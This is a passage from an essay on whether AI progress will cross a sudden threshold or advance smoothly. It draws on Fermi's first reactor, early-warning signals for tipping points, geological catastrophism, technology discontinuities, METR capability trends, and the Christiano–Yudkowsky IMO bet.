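On 2 December, the group gradually pulled out the last rod of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons and holds the reaction back. According to Atomic Archive's *Assembly for the Test*, Fermi pointed to a spot on the graph and said the line would rise to it and level off. A few minutes later it did, and he was right about the next few steps too. With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006 and the intensity doubled roughly every minute. It grew this slowly because a small percentage of the neutrons emerge late. The group stopped the reaction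 at about half a watt. If nothing had slowed it down, another half hour would have multiplied the power about a billion times.

Yudkowsky is right that a tiny change in k can make an enormous difference, and that a nearly critical pile existed only shortly before the critical one. Anyone who judged the project by the useful power it produced would have had no warning. But Fermi's theory made many predictions about the pile while it was still below the threshold. If the materials had been too poor for a chain reaction at any size, R²/A would have risen as the pile grew, and the group would have known well before adding the top layer. According to Atomic Archive's *Computations Forecast Success*, the US government was confident enough to negotiate with DuPont over a $350 million plant based on the pile before anyone had shown that the pile worked.

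Fermi also knew which number to watch, and nobody has found an equivalent of k for AI that both sides accept. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they don't know how capable an AI must be to start a chain of AIs that build better AIs. Such a threshold may still exist, since uranium had a critical size before anybody knew how to calculate it. The pile is good evidence that a small step can have huge effects, but it doesn't justify confidence that AI will behave the same way. Someone who takes the comparison seriously could estimate how much each improvement in AI helps produce the next one, and forecast how that figure will change.

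### Warning signs before tipping points

Fermi noticed that when k was just below the threshold of 1, the pile's intensity took a long time to settle. With a control rod a centimetre from its critical position, the response time was about four hours. Many systems slow down like this as they approach a tipping point, where a small further push causes a large and often lasting change. People could use this slowing as a warning even if they don't know the mechanism.

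Scheffer and colleagues (2009) reviewed the evidence in *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions*, with examples ranging from lakes and the climate to epileptic seizures and financial markets. The usual illustration is a ball in a bowl. As conditions change, the bowl becomes shallower, so the ball takes longer to roll back after each knock. Scientists call this slower recovery critical slowing down. Because the effects of each knock last longer, they add up, and the ball moves further from the bottom. Its position also becomes more like its position a moment earlier.

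In the simplest model, a fraction a of each disturbance survives into the next period. If random knocks have a variance of σ², the variance of the system is:

σ² / (1 − a²)

This is about 1.3σ² when a is 0.5, 5.3σ² when a is 0.9, and 50σ² when a is 0.99. Like the activity of the pile, it grows without limit as a approaches the threshold.

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter et al., 2011) tested the idea on a whole lake. Small fish dominated the lake, and over three years the researchers gradually added largemouth bass, which eat them, while monitoring a neighbouring lake for comparison. The warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. *Reversal of a Cyanobacterial Bloom in Response to Early Warnings* (Pace et al., 2017) tested whether acting on such signs could help. The researchers added nutrients to a lake until the signs of an approaching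 algal bloom appeared, then stopped, and the bloom soon subsided.

The method can miss sudden changes too. During the last ice age, Greenland repeatedly warmed by many degrees within decades. In *Tipping Points: Early Warning and Wishful Thinking*, Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010) looked for warning signs in ice cores from the period and found none. They concluded that random fluctuations had probably caused the jumps. In the illustration, a hard enough knock can throw the ball out of the bowl even if the bowl has not become shallower.

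Warning signs can also give false alarms. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated systems that could collapse only by chance, and found warning signs unusually often in the data from those that did. Researchers who study only famous collapses can therefore overestimate how well the signs work. In *Early Warning Signals Also Precede Non-Catastrophic Transitions*, Kéfi and colleagues (2013) found that one of these signs, slower recovery from disturbances, may also appear before smooth, reversible changes. The signs can indicate that a system is becoming less stable without showing whether it is about to change abruptly.

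The most prominent current dispute is about the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that includes the Gulf Stream and carries warm water north. *Warning of a Forthcoming Collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) used sea temperatures since 1870 to estimate that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% range of 2025 to 2095. Barnett's opponent gave similar figures for the Gulf Stream. But *Uncertainties Too Large to Predict Tipping Times of Major Earth System Components from Historical Data* (Ben-Yami et al., 2024) found that the estimated date ranges from 2050 to 8065, depending on the choice of data and assumptions.

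In a 2025 study, Baker and colleagues ran 34 climate models under extreme conditions and found that the circulation weakened in all of them but did not collapse completely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept part of it going. In another 2025 study, Drijfhout and colleagues followed model runs beyond 2100 and found that, under high emissions, the deep northern part eventually shut down in every model they examined. At the start of 2026, researchers broadly expected the circulation to weaken but disagreed about whether and when it would collapse. They have measured it directly and continuously only since 2004, so longer records are indirect.

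This uncertainty weakens the Gulf Stream example. A forecaster can be more confident about 2100 than about 2040 only if the collapse is very likely by 2100, and the evidence for that consists of uncertain readings of the path so far.

Critical slowing down is also hard to apply to AI. The method works for systems that stay near a resting state and recover from disturbances, as a lake does. AI's abilities have been growing for years, so it isn't clear what they would recover to, and more variable benchmark scores could have many ordinary causes. The absence of these warning signs is therefore very weak evidence against a threshold.

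### Sudden change in geology

Geologists have long preferred gradual causes. In the 1830s, Charles Lyell persuaded many of them to explain the Earth's features by slow processes they could still observe, such as erosion. Stephen Jay Gould (1965) argued in *Is Uniformitarianism Necessary?* that this tradition had conflated two ideas. One is that the laws of nature don't change over time, which every science assumes. The other is that rates of change stay roughly the same, which is a claim that evidence can refute. Gould thought that the evidence had refuted it, and that the belief had discouraged geologists from considering new hypotheses. A giant flood obeys the same laws as a stream, and a sudden takeoff likewise would not require AI to start working on new principles.

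The geologist J Harlen Bretz encountered this belief in the 1920s while studying the Channeled Scabland in Washington State, where deep, dry canyons cut through hard volcanic rock. In 1923 he began to argue that a vast flood had carved them in a very short time. Several prominent geologists rejected the idea at a 1927 meeting in Washington, D.C., although most of them had little or no experience of the area. They preferred slower erosion as an explanation and asked where so much water could have come from, which Bretz could not satisfactorily answer.

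Joseph Pardee, another geologist, supplied much of the answer in the early 1940s. He described gravel ripples several metres high on the floor of a former glacial lake in Montana. They had the same shape as the ripples on a stream bed, but only an immense, fast current could have made them, so the lake must have emptied suddenly. In the 1950s Bretz and his colleagues found giant ripples in the Scabland too. A group of geologists toured the region in 1965 and sent Bretz a telegram saying they had all become catastrophists. Later research supported Bretz on the cause but not on the number of floods, concluding that there had been dozens.

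The theory that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs won acceptance faster. Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues wanted to know how long a thin layer of clay from the time of the extinction had taken to form. They planned to measure its iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but arrives slowly in dust from space, and they assumed that it arrived at a steady rate. *Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction* (1980) reported iridium at about 30 times the background level in Italy, 160 times in Denmark and 20 times in New Zealand, which made that assumption untenable.

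They considered whether an exploding star could have supplied the iridium, but that should also have left a form of plutonium, and they found none. An asteroid about 10 kilometres wide would explain the amount of iridium. If one had hit the Earth, other scientists should find the same layer around the world, mineral grains damaged by a violent shock, and probably a huge crater of the right age. Scientists found all three over the next decade. The crater, at Chicxulub in Mexico, is about 180 kilometres across. Some scientists still think that volcanic eruptions in India played a large part in the extinction, but few now doubt the impact.

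The preference for gradual causes helped delay acceptance of Bretz's largely correct flood theory by about 40 years. This supports the worry that people who treat smooth change as the default will reject a true theory of sudden change. But Bretz's theory and the asteroid-impact theory both eventually prevailed because they implied specific findings that slow processes made very unlikely, such as gravel ripples several metres high and sediment with 160 times the usual iridium. Although the events were long over, the theories predicted evidence that nobody had yet found. Supporters of the threshold view can't wait for the evidence a takeoff leaves behind, so they need evidence from before it, more like Fermi's readings.

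These successes are also a selective sample. In 1950 Immanuel Velikovsky claimed in *Worlds in Collision* that Venus and Mars had nearly struck the Earth in ancient times. Astronomers rejected the idea, and later evidence gave them no reason to reconsider. Bretz's critics could reasonably think his flood unlikely at first and ask where the water came from. Their mistake was giving too little weight to the canyons, which were evidence for a flood even before anyone had found its source.

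## Whether smooth AI progress is itself a risky prediction

As with Bretz's flood theory, predictions support the gradual view only if they could have failed. If its supporters can choose what to measure after seeing what happens, they risk very little, because at least one of the many possible measures will usually look smooth.

### Naming the curves in advance

In a 2021 conversation between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky again complained that people can fit almost any invention into a smooth trend afterwards. (Ajeya Cotra is a researcher who forecasts AI progress.)

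Christiano replied that if Yudkowsky was right, the two of them had plenty to bet on. If some measure always turns out to have been smooth, but nobody can tell beforehand which one, then many of the measures people name beforehand must jump. A supporter of the gradual view should therefore give each named measure a higher chance of staying smooth than Yudkowsky would, and the two could score their forecasts. The only way around this that Christiano could see was to say that nobody can even think of the relevant measures in advance, which he found absurd.

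Suppose, for example, that the two sides name ten independent lines. The gradual view gives each a 90% chance of staying smooth for three years, and the threshold view gives each 75% (both numbers are invented). If all ten stay smooth, the odds move towards the gradual view by a factor of about 6. If three break, the odds move towards the threshold view by a factor of about 4.

Cotra similarly proposed that they choose a set of performance measures and bet on whether more than a certain number would break upwards within two or three years. Yudkowsky agreed in principle, and thought their disagreement would show up better across many benchmarks than in any single one. But he doubted that they could agree on what counted as a break.

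Christiano expects smooth progress only in things that many people are trying hard to improve. In Cotra's example, that includes the cost of travelling a mile but not the height flown by the first aeroplanes. This makes the view easier to test, because we know where jumps should be rare. But supporters can also excuse any jump by saying that too few people had been trying. To rule that out, they would have to say beforehand how much effort is enough.

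### How far ahead of trend AlphaGo was

In September 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed whether AlphaGo broke a trend. Christiano measured progress in stones, the extra pieces a weaker Go player starts with as a handicap. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980. He thought the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 was four or five stones better than the best programs of 2012, which was only slightly ahead of the trend. But DeepMind's next system gained about eight more stones. After allowing for its extra computing power, he estimated that this system was about five or six years ahead of the trend.

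The obvious measure of progress was Elo, a rating system in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins (a 200-point gap means about three wins in four). Yudkowsky distrusted it because he worried that somebody had looked back and found a measure that made progress seem predictable again.

Christiano answered that by a stone he meant a fixed gap in Elo, about 230 points, and he redid the calculation in Elo. DeepMind's later system was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years. It took roughly five, so the system was 11 years ahead of schedule. He subtracted at least two years for better hardware and a little more because programs that play against themselves tend to get inflated ratings, which left seven to nine years. He later added a note giving his best guess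 as ten, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5".

The change of unit didn't rescue the trend, then. Checking the figures more carefully moved Christiano's estimate towards Yudkowsky's side.

Christiano also pointed out that the graph of Go progress he had used dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed, so nobody had drawn it to make AlphaGo look normal. But the trend it showed failed as a forecast. The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the same kind of trend in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and wrote that programs might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016.

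Still, AlphaGo's win over Lee didn't surprise everyone. Yudkowsky remembered that expert forecasters had given AlphaGo only a 20% chance, but a reader checked two forecasting sites, and both had put its chance at about 65% shortly before the match. By then, people knew that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion.

Christiano attributed the jump to DeepMind's investment in a problem that few people had worked on. Anyone forecasting Go from the 2014 graph would therefore have needed to add that the forecast held only while big companies stayed away. He accepted that takeoff would be extremely fast if AI's skill at improving AI rose as quickly as the skill of DeepMind's Go programs had, but he thought such jumps unlikely in a large industry.

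### How a score can create a jump

Some jumps come from how people score AI performance. Suppose a task has ten steps, a single mistake ruins it, and an AI has the same chance p of getting each step right. Its chance of finishing the task is p¹⁰. The table also shows how many steps a task can have before the AI's chance of finishing it falls to 50%.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of finishing ten steps | Number of steps it can finish half the time |
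|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 3 |
| 90% | 35% | 7 |
| 95% | 60% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 69 |

Raising an AI's accuracy at each step from 95% to 99% lets it finish tasks five times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) works out this relationship and finds that task length can grow exponentially even while gains in accuracy are shrinking. Real models are more complicated, because their accuracy changes during a long task and they sometimes correct their own mistakes.

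This effect was central to a dispute about language models a few years ago. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that some abilities, such as reasoning in several steps, appeared suddenly as models got larger. Models did no better than chance up to a certain size, and then did much better. The researchers called these abilities emergent, and *Emergence* (2025) mentions a list of 137 of them.

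In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the suddenness often came from the scoring. Many tests give credit only for an exactly correct answer. When they used measures that gave partial credit, or looked at the probability that a model gave to the right answer, they saw steady improvement. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple example in which a model's probability for the correct answer could rise from 1% to 45% on every question while its score stayed at zero, because a wrong answer was slightly more probable each time.

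Later work partly supported both sides. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the choice of measure explains some emergent abilities but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp changes on measures that give partial credit, and inside models during training.

Even a jump that comes from the scoring can have real effects. If a company wants an AI to do a ten-step job unsupervised, an AI that succeeds 11% of the time may be useless to it, while one that succeeds 90% of the time may be very valuable. Someone tracking the smooth measure of accuracy could have seen the change coming, but it would still be abrupt for the company. The threshold view, as defined, can therefore be right about effects even where the gradual view is right about the underlying ability.

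### Predicting abilities before they appear

If a jump in ability reflects smooth underlying progress, researchers should be able to find that progress and use it to forecast the jump, but they have had mixed success. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that under controlled conditions, accuracy on a task often follows a simple curve as developers use more computing power for training. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes methods that use a model's results on easier, related tasks to predict its later abilities, but these predictions get worse for new combinations of tasks and types of model. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still calls reliable prediction a challenge, partly because performance on some tasks falls as models get larger, or falls before it improves.

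Some of the most precise forecasts come from looking inside small models. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied the ability to notice that a sequence is repeating and copy what came next last time. This ability usually appears suddenly during training. Before it appears, the model forms a component that tracks the previous item in the sequence. Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random starting points, and recorded when each formed the component and when it gained the ability.

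The time at which the component formed predicted almost perfectly which models would gain the ability first, and it gave a typical warning of 975 training steps, about 15% of the training run. The models' overall error rate predicted the order equally well but gave only about 50 steps of warning, when the jump had practically begun. Early signs of the ability in the models' behaviour didn't help predict the timing at all.

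Howe then fixed the forecasting rule and tested it on new models. The rule gave a 300-step window in which the ability should appear, and was right for 10 of 10 larger models and 9 of 10 models trained on a different artificial language. Next, Howe designed a language in which the component was useful for another reason, and trained ten models that couldn't develop the copying ability. The component formed in all ten, so the simple rule gave a false alarm every time. A rule that also required early signs of copying gave no false alarms.

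These forecasts resemble Fermi's, because Howe also knew which quantity to watch and why it mattered. A supporter of the threshold view could point out that watching only the models' behaviour would have given almost no warning. A supporter of the gradual view could answer that better measurements did find a warning. But Howe's method works only for abilities whose mechanism researchers already understand, and so far only in small models.

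### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has studied how often technologies in general make sudden jumps. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. If somebody reaches 800 five years later, that is 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, so the jump is 95 years ahead of trend. AI Impacts counts a jump of at least 10 years as a discontinuity and calls one of at least 100 years large. It calls a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out.

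The group looked at 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. It found at least one discontinuity in 20 of the trends and a large one in 15. Ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile, caused jumps that were both large and robust. The group found no discontinuity in the performance of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018, and none from AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the boom in neural networks.

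AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so jumps should be rarer in technology as a whole. *A prior for technological discontinuities* looked at 50 technologies and found big discontinuities in 12. If a third of those proved large and robust on closer study, about 8% of the technologies would have one, compared with 32% of the trends AI Impacts examined. AI Impacts also found about one large, robust jump per 1,000 years of each trend, although many of those years were centuries ago, when records were poor and progress was slow.

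These figures support the gradual view's claim that big jumps are uncommon. They also show that a prediction of smooth progress can be wrong, because some trends broke, including ones that powerful organisations were trying hard to improve. In 1957, when both superpowers badly wanted faster weapons, the first intercontinental missile raised the speed at which a weapon could cross the Atlantic by about 500 years' worth of progress.

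Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains how such a jump can come from steady progress. A missile that flies unpowered for most of its journey has to be very fast to cross an ocean at all. Rockets could therefore improve gradually for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, then beat it by a huge margin as soon as they had the range. Similarly, the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane was already about as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909, but it couldn't fly far enough. By the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, aeroplanes were about four times as fast as ships. Grace argues that people could have foreseen the missile jump by watching the trend in rocket speed.

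AI Impacts also found a good example of the problem with choosing a curve afterwards. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the faster-than-exponential curve that British warships had been following. The second curve fits the earlier data better, but it predicted ships of unlimited size by around the late 1860s, and nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

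Like Yudkowsky, Bensinger doubted that bridge lengths are more than slight evidence about whether an undiscovered algorithm could make AI far more capable. Cotra replied that the study is about how often people find a single innovation that greatly improves something they are already working hard on. That makes it relevant to how AI will develop, but it can't rule out a jump.

### AI capability trends in 2026

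Someone who only rules out a ten-year discontinuity in AI has predicted almost nothing, because a jump of that size would be extraordinary. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes human experts. In early 2025 METR found that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings. A model ten years ahead of one with a five-hour time horizon could do tasks that would take a person more than 300 years of full-time work.

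The test therefore has to be stricter, and AI progress has not followed a single smooth line under stricter tests. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, compared several possible curves on four measures, including METR's time horizons and its own index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Progress had sped up on three of the four. The best explanation was a one-off jump when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, which gives models few attempts at unusual programming problems and no outside tools. Epoch AI noted that the other three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically, which makes training easier.

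METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, also found faster growth in recent years. The doubling time was 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. The best model in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. Extending the three trends from there gives the following forecasts for November 2026:

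| Trend | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 18 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 35 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 87 hours |

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November update put recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 hours of human work, a working week. The trend since 2023 came close to that figure. The longest-running trend was too low by a factor of two, and the most recent one was too high by about the same factor. Anyone could have drawn all three smooth curves in January 2026, so a person who chose between them in November would deserve no credit. One METR employee did make forecasts at the start of the year, when the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by year's end. Within about a month, the employee judged the software forecasts much too conservative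 in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

Measures of AI progress differ on whether it sped up again during 2026. Faisal reports that time horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months, with no break in the trend. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR attributed most of the increase to AI's contribution to research. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this estimate closely. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up of its own in October.

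A doubling of research speed doesn't contradict the gradual view. Christiano had described takeoff as a series of such doublings, each giving warning of the next. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the finding as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress.

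Choosing a different success rate can also change how sudden a new model's improvement looks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the length of tasks that Claude models could complete half the time rose from 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released three months later. The length of tasks they could complete 80% of the time rose only from 49 minutes to 70. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at the 50% success rate and on it or slightly below at 80%.

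Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that none of these measures has a true scale. Degrees Celsius are equal steps in temperature, but nobody knows whether equal steps on a benchmark are equal steps in ability. For the same models, Epoch AI's index rises in a fairly straight line while time horizons curve sharply upwards. If hours were the true scale, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be bigger than all the progress before it. Lewis adds that the index and the time horizons may share measurement errors, so the fact that both show a speed-up in 2024 is weaker evidence than it seems.

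If so, "smooth" only has meaning relative to a chosen scale. Supporters of the gradual view can still make a risky prediction by choosing a scale in advance, but success would show that they can forecast progress on that scale, not that ability itself grows smoothly.

The doubling time in METR's trend holds up well when the analysis allows for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that it never changed by more than 10%, although the time horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of two or more. The time horizons may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those of the tasks that AI completed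 at OpenAI, and 41 times those at Google.

Progress also looks different where success is hard to check. In METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that call for more judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new tests for AI and judged none of them useful. A count of useful designs could stay at zero for a long time while the designs improved, then rise quickly once they became good enough to use.

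### Which results would have counted against the gradual view

Scores on single tests can change much faster than the combined measures. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test that puts an AI in unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz.

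It is easy to draw a smooth curve through the ARC-AGI-3 scores, even though they look like a jump. If the odds of success had started at 1 to 99 and doubled every month, the score would have been 1% in March, 14% in July and 72% in November. Nobody seems to have published that curve in March, so it can't count as a success for the gradual view. If a supporter of that view had predicted in March that a new reasoning test would take several years to go from almost nothing to 70%, the ARC-AGI-3 results would have shown the prediction was wrong.

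The table compares some versions of the gradual view that a supporter could have chosen in advance.

| Prediction | What it would have ruled out | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons keep doubling every seven months | A time horizon well above 20 hours | Failed |
| Epoch AI's index follows one straight line from 2023 | A lasting change in its slope | Failed |
| Time horizons keep to their trend since 2023 | A time horizon far from 35 hours | Roughly correct |
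| New reasoning tests take years to go from 1% to 70% | A rise of this size within a year | Failed |
| No model is ten years ahead of trend | A time horizon of hundreds of years | Correct, but very safe |

The failures count against the claim that AI's trends stay fixed. They are weaker evidence for the threshold view, because in most of them progress became two or three times as fast, while Yudkowsky expects a far larger change. Even the biggest recent jump on a combined index was small by historical standards. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines Claude Mythos Preview, which was about half a year ahead of trend on Anthropic's version of the index. The jump may have come from an unusually large amount of computing power, in which case later models could fall back towards the trend.

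### Adjusting the side assumptions

Both sides can explain such results without giving up their main claims. After ARC-AGI-3, a supporter of the gradual view can say that developers hadn't yet worked on this kind of test, or that the scoring exaggerated the change. When METR's trend continues, a supporter of the threshold view can say that the threshold lies further ahead, or that developers train their models for the tasks METR uses.

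Jang's *Underdetermination at the frontier* connects this problem to an argument by the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. They held that nobody can test a scientific theory on its own, because every prediction also depends on other assumptions. When a prediction fails, scientists can change one of those assumptions and keep the theory. Jang quotes a report on a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found a similar pattern in a related dispute about automating AI research. People who expect rapid progress treat each obstacle as temporary, while people who expect a plateau say that the tasks AI can already do are unusually easy to automate. The report concluded that it would be hard to settle the dispute in advance with evidence.

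Changing a side assumption is sometimes the right response to a failed prediction. In 1846 Uranus was not following the orbit that Newton's laws predicted. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where it should be, and astronomers found Neptune there. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers looked for Vulcan, but it didn't exist, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the orbit. Both proposals were reasonable, and both gave astronomers a place to look.

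Supporters of the gradual view can take the same kind of risk when they explain the recent acceleration. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026 when time horizons were doubling about every three and a half months, attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. Developers could increase their spending on it quickly because they had started from so little. That source of growth should run out once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their computing budgets, so the post predicts that progress will probably slow in 2026 or 2027. By November 2026, the doubling time had hardly changed.

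## What the near-term predictions made by each side have shown

In their 2021 discussions, Christiano and Yudkowsky made at least six forecasts that people can now check against events. They gave rival probabilities for only one, about the International Mathematical Olympiad. For the others, a reader has to judge from the conversation who thought the outcome more likely. The table shows how the six stood in early December 2026.

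| Forecast | Outcome so far | Who gave it more probability | Bearing on a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025 | True | Yudkowsky | Very little |
| AI investment reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, then trillions, before takeoff | First part true | Christiano | Indirect |
| AI automates AI research gradually | Under way, speed disputed | Christiano | Fairly direct |
| Coding assistants grow smoothly in value | Useful, but growth far faster than he guessed | Christiano for smooth growth, Yudkowsky for a jump | Some |
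| Nvidia loses its high markup | Wrong as of late 2025, no deadline | Christiano (Yudkowsky made no forecast) | Very little |
| World output grows 10% in a year before any catastrophe | Not yet | Christiano | Direct, but probably late |

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

About 8% of the school students who compete in the International Mathematical Olympiad win gold. In November 2021 Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be at all surprised if 2023 brought shocking headlines about AI proving theorems and an AI then won gold in 2024. Christiano put the chance of gold in 2024 at about 1%, soon raised it to perhaps 2%, and gave less than 4% for gold by the end of 2025. When a reader mentioned that the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of gold by 2025 at about 8%, Yudkowsky replied that his own estimate was 16% or more.

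Christiano, who had been at the Olympiad in 2008, then looked through ten recent contests and imagined a very impressive theorem-proving program attempting each one. Gold seemed unlikely in four of them, tough but possible in another four, and quite possible in two. He had forgotten how often solving four of the six problems was enough for gold. He raised his probability of an AI winning gold to 8% and kept 4% for the narrower claim that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which is usually the sixth.

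*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, which Christiano posted in February 2022, gave the final terms. Christiano put the chance that an AI would win gold at the IMO in any year from 2022 to 2025 below 8%, and he listed Yudkowsky's estimate as above 16%. The AI had to be built before the contest and keep to its time limits. Neither man cared whether the developer published the system, although the original challenge had required it. Yudkowsky could still have raised his number to earn more credit if he won, but he didn't, so Christiano treated it as exactly 16%.

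In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems solved four problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 28 points, enough for silver. But experts had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the computation took two to three days. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that in July 2025 a version of Google's Gemini solved five problems within the time limit, working in ordinary language. The contest's coordinators gave it 35 points out of 42. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), an OpenAI model graded by three former medallists also scored 35, exactly the threshold for gold. Neither model solved the sixth problem.

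Before the contest, Christiano commented on Manifold's prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* to explain how he would judge the result. The developers had to finish their system before 15 July and give it no more time than the students had. They couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the best. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that outsiders can't easily compare such results when companies don't disclose their methods beforehand, because hints or parallel attempts can turn a bronze performance into a gold one. Google had in fact given Gemini some general hints and a collection of good solutions to other problems. Christiano's terms didn't forbid this, and he confirmed that the market should pay out.

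The likelihood ratio is therefore 16/8, or 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour, which Christiano called one bit of credit. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92/84, or about 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favour. His original forecast of 4% would have made Yudkowsky's advantage 4 to 1, or two bits, but he had raised it to 8% within a week, after looking at old problems rather than at any new AI.

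A reader who started with odds of 2 to 1 for the gradual view and treated the two men's probabilities as those of their theories would now be at even odds. That is probably too large a shift. One commenter thought onlookers should shift their views by about 5%, because neither man had put much effort into the question, and Christiano agreed that doubling Yudkowsky's weight was unreasonable as general advice. Another commenter guessed that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%. If so, many people who expected gradual progress would have won the same bet.

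Christiano had also said in advance that a loss would raise his probability of a hard takeoff (his term for a fast one) from 30% to perhaps 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort mattered more than gradual increases in model size. But he said a loss wouldn't contradict his claim that progress is continuous in crowded areas, because AI theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate and few people had invested in it. This excuse is more persuasive than most because he gave it three years before he lost.

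In 2021 Christiano suggested predicting whether an AI that won gold would solve all six problems, which would have tested abruptness better. He put the chance at only 20% and guessed that Yudkowsky might say 50%, since Yudkowsky expected AI to pass quickly through the human range. Both winning models solved five. Christiano's probability for gold with at least one problem unsolved was therefore 8% × 80%, or 6.4%, and Yudkowsky's would have been 16% × 50%, or 8%. This lowers the ratio in Yudkowsky's favour from 2 to 1.25. The 50% was Christiano's guess, so the calculation can't settle anything between them, but it shows how much the choice of question matters.

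The best AI score rose from 28 points in 2024 to 35 in 2025, a gain of one problem, though the 2025 models also needed far less time and no help with translation. Yudkowsky won a bet about timing, but the scores alone don't show a large jump.

The episode fits another of Yudkowsky's claims better. He had asked Christiano how far ahead anyone can reliably say that AI will not do something, and thought the limit was about two years. He recalled asking a group of leading AI researchers for the least impressive thing that AI definitely couldn't do within two years. Only one answered, naming a set of language puzzles called Winograd schemas, and AI solved them the year after the deadline. Forecasters also expected AI to take longer to win Olympiad gold than it did. Their median forecast was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, 2028 in 2023 and 2026 in 2024. Traders on prediction markets still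 thought gold was unlikely in 2025 shortly before it happened.

Christiano thought he had made a common mistake, overestimating how hard tasks in one's own field are for machines. He also noted that Yudkowsky had picked the question on which they disagreed most, which made a bad estimate more likely to turn up. Even so, progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

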